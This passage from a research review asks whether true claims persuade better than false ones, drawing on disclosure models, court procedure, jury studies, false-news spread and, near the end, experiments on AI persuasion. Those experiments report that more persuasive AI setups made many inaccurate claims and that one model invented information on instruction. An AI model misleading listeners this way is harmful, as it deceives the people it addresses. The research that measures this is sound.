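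If a buyer naively assumes that a silent seller has an average car, every seller whose car scores below average will keep quiet. A rival can make up for this naivety. Suppose a judge must set damages between £0 and £100,000. She guesses £50,000 if she hears nothing, and she believes the documents she sees without wondering about the rest. Both sides hold the complete file, which supports £30,000. The claimant would like to hide it, but the defendant saves £20,000 by producing it. If the claimant shows her a few pages that suggest £80,000, the defendant has even more reason to produce the others. Any mistake the judge makes costs one side money, and that side can correct it by giving her the whole file.

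This works only if the two sides want opposite things, both have the evidence, and the judge understands it. When the parties' interests are less opposed, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may not be enough unless the judge is also sceptical. For instance, two builders bidding to repair a wall might both prefer that the owner never learn the wall is sound.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that competition can even reduce what people learn, using an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of consumers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can reveal how well its own drug works for each consumer or reveal nothing. If both reveal, each sells to 34% of consumers, and if neither does, each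 sells to 25%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%. So each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and consumers learn nothing. If each could also test and publicise the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Litigants have this power, since a defendant can produce evidence about the claimant's case as well as her own.

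In laboratory versions of these games, people who receive information are often too naive about what senders have hidden. Adding a competing sender has led to more disclosure and left receivers better off, although they were no better at interpreting silence. This supports the idea that a rival can partly make up for a judge's lack of suspicion.

### Biased juries and costly evidence

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modeled a civil trial in which, as in real trials, evidence costs money and jurors start with opinions. The model's jury also treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has shown only what helps it. The jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

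A simple version shows how this can happen. A buyer says that a shipment of bottles leaks, and in fact two thirds of them do. Each side can test bottles for £1 each. The buyer shows the jury only leaking bottles, and the seller shows only sound ones. If the jury sees L leaking bottles and S sound ones, it awards the buyer £270 × L/(L + S). Ignoring luck, one more test gains the buyer

270 × ⅔ × S/(L + S)²

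and saves the seller

270 × ⅓ × L/(L + S)².

Each side stops testing when another test is worth £1. Setting the two expressions equal gives L = 2S, so the jury sees two leaking bottles for every sound one, which is the true ratio. Each side tests 60 bottles. The buyer shows 40 leaking ones, the seller shows 20 sound ones, and the award is £180. The truth has an advantage here because evidence for it is cheaper to find. The buyer needs one and a half tests on average to find a useful bottle, while the seller needs three.

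If the jury starts out favouring the seller, as though it had already seen 10 sound bottles, the seller shows 10 instead of 20 and the award stays at £180. But if the jury starts as though it had seen 30, the seller has no reason to test any, and the jury concludes that about 59% of the bottles leak rather than 67%. The jury's initial bias therefore leaves the award unchanged only if both sides still produce evidence.

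The result also depends on both sides paying the same price to test a bottle. If the seller could test bottles for 50p each, the jury would see equal numbers of leaking and sound bottles, and the award would fall to £135. A side that gets evidence more cheaply can therefore do better than the facts justify. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) raises a related concern, that how much each party investigates depends on what it can afford, which may lead to large inequalities.

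### Advocates or a neutral investigator

English and American courts mostly use an adversarial procedure, in which the parties gather and present the evidence. In the inquisitorial procedure common in continental Europe, the judge helps find the facts. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two, assuming that the judge's own investigation is, on average, as informative as what the parties know. The adversarial procedure still performed better, because the judge can place the burden of proof on one party and draw conclusions when that party produces nothing.

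For example, suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the claimant has an 80% chance of having proof, and if it is false, the defendant has a 20% chance of having proof against it. When neither side produces proof, the claim is false four times in five, since a claimant with a true claim would usually have proved it. A judge who then rules for the defendant will be right in 90% of all cases. A neutral investigator who finds proof half the time, whichever side is right, has to guess in the rest and will be right in only 75% overall. The judge's advantage depends on knowing which party was more likely to have proof.

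In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) give a different reason to use opposing parties, which is to motivate the search for evidence. Suppose an employer can't see how hard an investigator works and can base the investigator's pay only on the final decision. If the investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, it may cancel out and leave the decision the same as if he had done nothing. He then has little reason to look for both kinds, and a reason to hide one if he finds them. Two advocates, each paid when the decision goes their way, don't have this conflict. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result as showing that two opposed advocates either produce more information than one unbiased agent or cost less to employ.

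The laboratory evidence is less favourable to advocates. In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block and colleagues had a referee decide a dispute in which the party who deserved to lose, "Mr. Wrong", was hiding information that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the investigation while the referee stayed passive. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled it and the parties were only witnesses. When Mr. Wrong's opponent knew nothing about the hidden information, the inquisitorial version uncovered more of it and produced more accurate decisions. When the opponent had a clue about it, the adversarial version did better. Evidently an opponent has to know roughly where to look. Obfuscated arguments in AI debate pose the same problem, because the opponent doesn't know where the flaw is.

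*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) used data from this research to examine cases in which the decisive facts never came out. A judge in Shin's model should gain most from interpreting silence in these cases, but the inquisitorial referees were more accurate than the adversarial ones, who tended to split the disputed sum evenly. People may be worse than Shin's model assumes at working out what a party's silence means.

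Advocates may help more in countering judges' bias. In a 1972 experiment, John Thibaut and colleagues had either one person or two people on opposing sides present the facts of a case. The judges' initial bias had less influence on their decisions when two people presented the facts.

### When the speakers may lie

Witnesses can lie about things that no document settles. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, studied this with 324 students and multiple-choice mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers picked two students as experts and showed them the right answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who answered wrongly, and the other was paid the reverse. The listeners knew about these payments, but not which expert was which. They heard each expert say "a" or "b", with no reasons, and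 had 60 seconds to answer.

In theory, the listeners should have ignored both experts, because either could have been lying. According to the article's abstract, competition alone improved their decisions, but in the main comparison they showed no overall improvement over students who worked alone. Listeners did better when both experts told the truth. They seem to have assumed that rivals who agreed must be right, and this usually worked because the two rarely told the same lie.

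A $15 penalty for lying raised the chance that an expert told the truth by 44% and the chance that a listener answered correctly by 56%. A $1 penalty also made experts significantly more truthful, although a successful lie could earn an expert $5.50. The researchers found no significant difference between the effects of the two penalties, but with only 492 statements across all the set-ups, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Checking the experts' statements and replacing false ones with the right answer helped listeners, but did not make the experts more honest unless those caught lying also paid a penalty.

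Letting the experts argue produced the most informative result about the truth advantage. Each expert had up to three turns to give reasons, either written themselves or chosen from a list of good and bad ones. In these arguments, the helpful expert always told the truth and the other always lied, so listeners could no longer rely on agreement between them. The listeners still answered better than both students working alone and listeners who had heard only the answers, so the reasons must have helped them recognise which expert was right.

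The problems came from the SAT, a standard American university admission test, and many students could check a solution once they saw it. In a further analysis in *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that hearing reasons closed the gap between students with low and high SAT mathematics scores, but not the gap between easy and difficult problems. Reasons seem to have helped weaker students most with problems that somebody could explain in a minute.

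### How often juries are right

Researchers usually can't score real juries this way, because nobody knows which verdict is correct. Boudreau and McCubbins quote the legal scholar Shari Seidman Diamond, who writes that there is no "gold standard of truth" to compare a verdict with.

Researchers rarely know whether a verdict was correct, so they usually compare it with the judge's opinion. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. The judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases. In 19%, the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted, and in 3% the jury convicted a defendant whom the judge would have acquitted. In 2005, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found about the same level of agreement in more than 300 trials from four American jurisdictions.

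Chance could account for much of the 78% agreement between judges and juries. Kalven and Zeisel's juries convicted 67% of defendants, and the judges would have convicted 83%. If both had decided at those rates without looking at the evidence, they would still have agreed about 61% of the time. Judges and juries also heard the same witnesses and lawyers, so a persuasive liar could have fooled both.

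Agreement can still put a rough limit on accuracy. Suppose the judge and jury are equally accurate, being right with probability a, and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = agreement.

If a judge and jury are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, agreeing in 77% of trials means that each is right in about 87%. The statistician Bruce Spencer, who analysed the newer trials in 2007, also estimated that the juries were right in no more than 87% of them. Shared mistakes would make the true figure lower, since they increase agreement without increasing accuracy.

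With stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated that these juries convicted 86% of guilty defendants and 25% of innocent ones. If we treat the prosecutor as arguing that the defendant is guilty, this is a truth advantage of 61 percentage points. That is larger than most in the experiments on argument, but it includes the effects of fingerprints, recordings and everything else the jury saw. It also comes only from cases that went to trial, and the error rate for innocent defendants is uncertain by at least several points either way.

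### Stories and lawyers

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie think jurors decide by turning the evidence into a story. According to their story model, jurors work out what happened and why, then choose the verdict that best fits this account from those the judge has described. They are more confident when the story covers most of the evidence, is coherent, and has no good alternative. This should generally favor true accounts, because a true account can fit all the genuine evidence. But it also helps whichever side makes its account easier to follow.

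Pennington and Hastie tested this in 1988 with evidence from a murder trial. They gave each side's evidence to students either in the order the events happened (story order) or grouped by witness, as in a real trial. The facts were the same in every version. The table shows how many students voted to convict the defendant of murder.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
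| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Changing the order of the evidence could move the conviction rate by 47 points. When both sides used the same order, the rate was about 60%, whichever order they used. Good storytelling seems to help true and false cases alike, and its effects roughly cancel when both sides use it equally well.

However, lawyers differ in skill. James Anderson and Paul Heaton measured how much this matters in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), using murder cases in Philadelphia. About one in five poor defendants got a public defender, and the rest got court-appointed private lawyers. The assignment was close to random, so the two groups should have contained about the same share of guilty people. Compared with the appointed lawyers, the public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by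 19% and their chance of a life sentence by 62%.

The outcomes depended heavily on who represented the defendants, since the difference can't come from their guilt. Persuasive speaking was probably only part of the reason, because the public defenders worked in teams with investigators, while the court paid appointed lawyers little for preparation. Many of the cases also ended in a plea, without a jury hearing any argument. Because nobody knows which defendants were guilty, the study can't show whether the better lawyers made the outcomes more accurate.

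### Rules that open argument lacks

Unlike a conversation or a newspaper, a court has protections such as the penalty for perjury. The experts in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment paid whenever they named the wrong answer, but a real witness can mislead people without saying anything false. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing had asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer answered that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means it to mislead. It said that the questioning lawyer should have pressed him. The law thus relies on the opponent to expose answers that are true but misleading.

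Disclosure rules make that easier. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. In criminal cases, prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours it. These rules bring a trial closer to the assumption that both sides hold the complete file. They also give the deserving party the sort of clue that made the adversarial version more accurate in Block's experiment.

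Cross-examination lets each side question the other's witnesses, which should help jurors who can't assess the evidence alone. Jurors often can't when the evidence is statistical. Suppose hair from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 2% of people have matching hair. A prosecutor might say there is a 98% chance he is guilty. His lawyer might reply that thousands of people in the city match too, so the evidence is worthless. Both are wrong. A juror who thought there was a 10% chance he was guilty before hearing about the hair should raise that to about 85%, because the match multiplies the odds of guilt by 50. When Thompson and Schumann (1987) gave students two fallacious arguments about matches of this kind, most failed to spot the mistake in at least one.

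Having an opposing lawyer or expert explain the mistake doesn't seem to work reliably. *Expert Evidence*, a research summary on the psychologist Margaret Kovera's website, reports that cross-examination did not make mock jurors better at noticing flaws in an expert's research. Opposing experts do identify such flaws, but hearing one testify tended to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, and no better at telling good research from bad.

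## Novelty, emotion and the spread of false news

Unlike a juror, who has to sit through the evidence and then give a verdict, someone scrolling through social media can ignore a story, share it without reading it, or believe it and tell nobody. Research on false news therefore has to distinguish whether people notice a claim, whether they share it and whether they believe it.

Suppose 1,000 people see a true headline and 1,000 others see a false one. In the first group, 200 people stop to read the story, 120 of them (60%) believe it, and 10 people share it. In the second group, 400 people stop to read, 120 of them (30%) believe the story, and 20 people share it. The false story's readers are half as likely to believe it, but it has twice as many readers, so it ends up with just as many believers. It also gets twice as many shares, which may then bring it more believers, partly because people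 rate claims as truer when they have seen them before.

A story that contradicts what people expect can interest them because it is surprising, but it also gives them a reason to doubt it. Someone who invents a story can make it as surprising as he likes because he is not limited to what happened, as an honest reporter is.

### True and false stories on Twitter

The best-known evidence that falsehood spreads better comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018). They started with stories that six fact-checking organisations had rated true, false or mixed. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to those organisations' websites, found the tweet each reply was answering, and collected its retweets.

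A cascade is a tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows it. If ten people post the same story independently and nobody retweets them, the story has ten cascades of one person each. The data covered about 126,000 cascades and 3 million people from 2006 to 2017.

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories spread further and faster on Twitter than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Popular accounts don't explain the gap, because people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average and tweeted less. After accounting for differences between the original posters, the researchers estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a truth. Removing automated accounts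 didn't change the main results.

True stories did lead in one respect, since a larger share of them had more than 1,000 separate cascades, which means that many people had posted them independently. This is a little like the advantage Mill claimed for truth, that people keep rediscovering it, although many of these people may have found the story in the same source, such as a newspaper.

To find out whether false stories were more novel, the researchers sampled about 5,000 users and compared the rumours they had retweeted with tweets they had been exposed to in the previous 60 days. A statistical model described each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. The researchers then used three measures of how far a rumour's mixture was from that of the earlier tweets. One was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually written as

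sum over topics of p × log2(p/q),

where p is a topic's share of the rumour and q is its share of the earlier tweets. If a rumour is 80% about health and 20% about politics, and the earlier tweets were 20% about health and 80% about politics, the divergence is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If the two mixtures match, it is zero.

False rumours were more novel on all three measures. But these measure whether a subject is new to a user, not whether the claim is surprising. A shocking story about a politician who already fills the user's feed could score low. The replies give more direct evidence of surprise. Replies to false stories contained more words associated with surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more associated with sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The difference in surprise was the largest. But people may also express surprise or disgust because they don't believe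 a story. Vosoughi and colleagues also say they cannot claim that novelty causes retweets.

The wording of the posts also seems to matter. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) found in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion* that emotional language helped explain why true and false cascades developed differently.

### How a small difference grows

A cascade that reaches more people is usually also deeper (more retweets removed from the original) and broader (more people at the same distance from it). Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore compared true and false cascades of equal size in the same Twitter data. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. In an interview in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander said that a true story and a false story that each reached 100 people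 would have spread in much the same way, but that false stories are more likely to reach 100 people.

Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news probably spread by similar processes and differ mainly in how infectious they are. In a simple model, suppose each person who posts a true story causes an average of 0.5 others to repost it. The average cascade will then contain 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 people. If a false story is 70% more infectious, each person causes an average of 0.85 reposts, and the average cascade contains 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 people. At the tenth step from the original post, the false story will average about 200 times as many reposts as the true one. A very large difference in reach is therefore poor evidence that people respond very differently to true and false claims.

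Cascade size may not account for all of the difference in spread between true and false rumours. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) looked at individual retweets and found that false rumours attracted more of them even after controlling for cascade size.

### The stories that fact-checkers choose

Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that somebody has reason to doubt, not routine news such as football scores. The true stories in the Twitter data had therefore seemed worth checking, and may be unlike most true news. Relying on replies with fact-checking links could add another bias if people are more likely to post these links under false stories that are already spreading.

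Vosoughi and colleagues tried to address this by having three students investigate rumours from 2016 that no fact-checking organisation had covered. Working separately, the students agreed on 90% of 13,240 cascades, and the false ones again spread further and faster than the true ones. This makes it less likely that the fact-checkers' choices created the gap. But the students were checking rumours picked out by an algorithm, not a sample of ordinary news.

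On Facebook, false posts spread more slowly. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) covered about a billion posts that American adults shared around the 2020 election. Among posts with at least 100 shares, those that fact-checkers rated false averaged 682 shares, compared with 919 for all posts. But Facebook was reducing the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted falsehoods, so the result reflects its policies as well as people's preferences. The researchers also had to compare false posts with posts in general, because fact-checkers had rated only about 2,000 of the widely shared posts true and about 114,000 false.

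Some of the apparent effect of falsehood may come from uncertainty. Fact-checkers rate many stories as partly true, and Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, found that this ambiguity was a better predictor than falsehood of how often a story reappeared. But their best model, which included both, explained less than 7% of the variation among 123 stories.

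False news can spread well and still be rare. The Twitter users studied in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* shared links from real news sites 43 times as often as links from false news sites.

### Whether people believe it

People rate true headlines as much more accurate than false ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In 298 of those results, participants rated true news as more accurate than false news. The average difference was 1.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), which is large by the standards of psychology.

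Pfänder and Altay call this difference discernment, and they measure separately whether people lean towards belief or doubt. If one group accepts 50% of true stories and 20% of false ones, and another accepts 80% and 50%, their discernment is the same. But the first group errs mostly by doubting true stories, and the second mostly by believing false ones.

Overall, participants leaned slightly towards doubt. In research on lie detection, by contrast, people tend to believe what they hear. The researchers suggest that people may trust news less than they trust one another. Participants were particularly doubtful of news that conflicted with their politics, but this added doubt fell about equally on true and false stories, so they were no worse at telling them apart.

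These experiments may make people look more discerning than they usually are. Asking participants to rate accuracy makes them think about it, and they may recognise a true headline because they have already read the story. The false headlines mostly came from fact-checking websites, which may favour clear falsehoods. In three papers that instead took headlines from news outlets shortly after publication, participants were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing the headlines.

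### Sharing without asking whether it is true

Many people share headlines that they would call false if asked, as Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues showed in a 2021 paper. Participants who judged accuracy called true headlines accurate about 56 percentage points more often than false ones. Another group said whether they would share the same headlines, and they chose true ones only about 6 points more often. Pennycook and Rand think most people want to share accurate news but don't stop to consider whether it is accurate. After the researchers messaged Twitter users and asked them to rate the accuracy of one headline, those users shared links from somewhat more reliable sources.

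Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because some people share false stories they believe. According to *Fake news zealots*, people mostly shared tweets they thought were true, but believing a tweet made them more likely to react to it when it was false. A reminder to think about accuracy would probably do little to stop someone who has already done so and wrongly judged a story to be true.

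Others may share a story mainly to show how angry they are. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues compared links to reliable and unreliable news sources on Facebook and Twitter. In three sets of Twitter data, the odds that a reply expressed outrage were 1.6 to 2.7 times as high when the link came from an unreliable source. Facebook links that received more angry reactions also received more shares from people who hadn't read them, but the same was true of other emotional reactions.

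To find out whether outrage causes sharing, McLoughlin and colleagues showed people 20 true and false headlines that differed in how much outrage they provoked. The 730 people asked about sharing were more willing to share the more outrageous headlines, whether true or false. A separate group of 745 rated the headlines' accuracy, and outrage had no clear effect on how well they told true from false, though the estimate was imprecise. Outrage therefore looks like one of Alexander's symmetric weapons, which unreliable sources happen to use more. McLoughlin and colleagues doubt that accuracy reminders will work well against it, because someone who shares a false but outrageous story can say she meant it was outrageous if true.

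Readers in the experiments by Fay and colleagues preferred to share truthful messages, so falsehood doesn't always have the advantage in sharing. Totals on social media may also be a poor guide to what typical users share. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) followed 664,391 American voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, about 0.3%, posted 80% of the fake news the group shared. These accounts didn't seem to be automated, and their posts reached 5.2% of registered voters on Twitter.

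Sharing of other political news was concentrated too, but less so. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 11,199 people, about 1.7% of the group, accounted for 80% of it. The amount of false news on Twitter therefore depended much more on how often a few thousand people posted than on how well everyone else could judge a claim.

### Verdicts and engagement scores

A judge in a debate or a consultancy has agreed to listen, so a persuader doesn't need a startling claim to get her attention. The judge also has to say which answer is correct, which makes her think about accuracy. The success of false news on Twitter is therefore weak evidence that false claims persuade judges better. Rating accuracy is closer to what a judge does, but participants in those studies mostly rated headlines, with little or no argument to examine. A persuader can also try to make a false answer sound ordinary, whereas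 the inventor of a false news story may want it to be surprising.

False news is usually more surprising than true news, but in the canoe puzzle the surprising answer is the true one. People might well share that answer more because it is surprising, and a judge might reject it for the same reason.

But when the score is engagement, such as clicks, replies and shares, nobody has to consider whether the claim is true. In the example of the two headlines, ranking by engagement would put the false story first, with 20 shares to 10, while ranking by what readers said they believed would put the true one first, by 60% to 30%. An engagement score also counts actions instead of people, so it gives the most weight to whoever posts most. Criticism can raise the score too. The Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024) quotes a warning from the outrage research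 that algorithms may promote an article when users are angry at it "for containing misinformation".

Accuracy can still affect engagement if someone else judges it for readers. On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers can write notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that engagement with a post fell substantially after it received a note rated helpful.

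## What happens to the advantage as persuaders improve

Researchers have measured the truth advantage only with particular persuaders, and AI persuaders are improving. A 15-point advantage with one AI model could grow, shrink or disappear with its successor.

### Three things skill could do

Skill might help true and false claims equally. In the canoe puzzle, a friendlier tone or a clearer sentence is as useful for arguing that the water level rises, which is false, as for arguing that it falls. Alternatively, skill might help true claims more, because better persuaders are better at finding evidence and true claims have more of it to find. A persuader arguing that the level falls can suggest testing it with a plastic cup and a stone, but that test would undermine a persuader arguing that it rises. Or a sufficiently skilled persuader might nearly always win, whether or not the claim is true.

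Success rates alone can be misleading, because the gap between them can shrink even when skill helps both sides equally. Suppose a persuader wins 60% of the time with true claims and 40% with false ones. Its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1 and about 0.67 to 1, so the odds for true claims are 2.25 times as high. A better persuader that doubles both odds wins 75% and 57% of the time, and one that multiplies them by eight wins 92% and 84%. The gap has then shrunk from 20 points to 8, although the ratio of the odds is still 2.25. If true and false claims are equally common, judge accuracy has also dropped from 60% to 54%.

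The ratio of the odds is therefore a better guide than the gap. It stays the same if skill helps both sides equally, rises if skill helps the true side more, and falls towards 1 if skilled persuaders can argue any claim convincingly. In a debate between equally skilled opponents, the true side's win rate should follow the same pattern as both improve.

A good test would use questions with known answers, randomly assign sides to persuaders at several levels of skill, measure their skill on separate questions, and give them judges with similar prior beliefs. If success rates are near 50%, it would need about 3,100 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between weak and strong persuaders in the advantage of arguing the true side. Jones and colleagues had 677 conversations for their analysis of confidence.

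The largest studies of persuasive skill include many more conversations than that, but they mostly concern political opinions. Researchers can use them to track how fast skill is growing, but can't measure a truth advantage on questions without a correct answer.

### Larger models and single messages

Making an AI model larger can make it more capable. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much larger models gain in persuasiveness. They had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The sizes of the two most advanced models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are not public, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters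 for each.

In spring 2024, 25,982 Americans each read one message or none, then said how far they agreed with the position it argued for. The researchers fitted this curve to the results:

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(size/average size).

The effect is measured in points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers report an average model size of 37.9 billion parameters. Because the effect grows with the natural logarithm of model size, doubling the size adds about 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9. A model that grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters would have to reach 700 billion to gain another 2.9 points.

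Even this estimate may overstate how much more persuasive larger models would be. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that a curve that levels off fitted somewhat better. It predicts that, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would be less than one point more persuasive, and one with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more. The first curve predicts gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points.

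The researchers suggest that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they followed instructions better. They gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on the subject, and one for arguing the assigned side. Models averaging 2 or less persuaded nobody, while GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus scored the full 3 and so couldn't improve on this measure. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer reliably predicted persuasion. Message length, readability and emotional or moral language didn't predict it either. The researchers warn that the score may stand in for something they didn't measure.

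If they are right, most of the growth in this experiment is not evidence about whether true claims are easier to argue. An off-topic message fails whether its claim is true or false, so learning to stay on topic should help both sides. Any difference between the sides would have to appear among models that can already write a competent argument, and by that point this measure of skill had almost stopped rising.

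### What makes an AI model persuasive in conversation

The ceiling on single messages did not apply to conversations. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5.

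The researchers compared several ways of making the models more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points, while giving it information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. Interactive messages in their studies were also not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the advantage of conversation may depend on how researchers set it up.

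Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. The researchers also built a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidates at every turn (best-of-N). This method added 2.3 points for two models with freely available weights and about 0.6 for commercial ones. According to the study's 2025 preprint, it raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

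A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than facts.

Factual claims persuade best, but many of those in the study were wrong. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The table compares the accuracy of more and less persuasive versions.

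| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 (average of all models) | −10 to −16 (GPT-4.5 and newer GPT-4o) |
| Reward model picks replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

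Combining the most persuasive choices would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. A model set up this way would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. The listener would therefore hear more than three times as many accurate claims and more than seven times as many inaccurate ones.

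This trade-off doesn't always hold. Among the models that the researchers had post-trained identically, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off also doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than facts, because the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims added anything after they accounted for the number of claims a model made. That number strongly predicted how persuasive the model was, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Perhaps a model that has to make 25 factual claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

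The researchers also told one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts and evidence. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this is much weaker evidence about the effect of invention than the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. In those experiments, telling GPT-4o to be accurate greatly reduced the false claims it made in favour of a theory and also weakened its case.

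### AI models against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer AI models with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions, and the AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

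To give the human side a better chance, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept the best. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters picked the policy positions that everybody would argue for, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The effect in the table is the change in opinion compared with people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

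| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

These leads are all far too large to be due to chance. Coaching may have helped the debaters a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The highest estimate for any individual person was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which is below the AI's average of about 14 points in the first two experiments.

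In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations to the charity. Listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Confident language doesn't explain the difference, since the AI used fewer words like "absolutely" than people did. Liu and colleagues had found the reverse with an older Claude model.

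### Whether this is superhuman persuasion

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". If this means beating the best available people at persuading strangers by text, the 2026 experiments come close to confirming it. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and nobody spoke aloud or met face to face.

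These models are nowhere near superhuman persuasion, if that means being able to convince almost anyone of almost anything. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. That is an impressive lead, but more than half of the opponents who talked to the AI still did not support the policy. The tie at human speed also suggests that, though the AI could make many more arguments in the same time, it had not found any that good debaters couldn't match.

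Listeners' attention limits what even a very persuasive model can do. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the listeners were paid volunteers. A campaign can't count on busy voters to spend that long arguing with a chatbot about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues note that reaching more people can matter more in mass persuasion than persuading each person more effectively.

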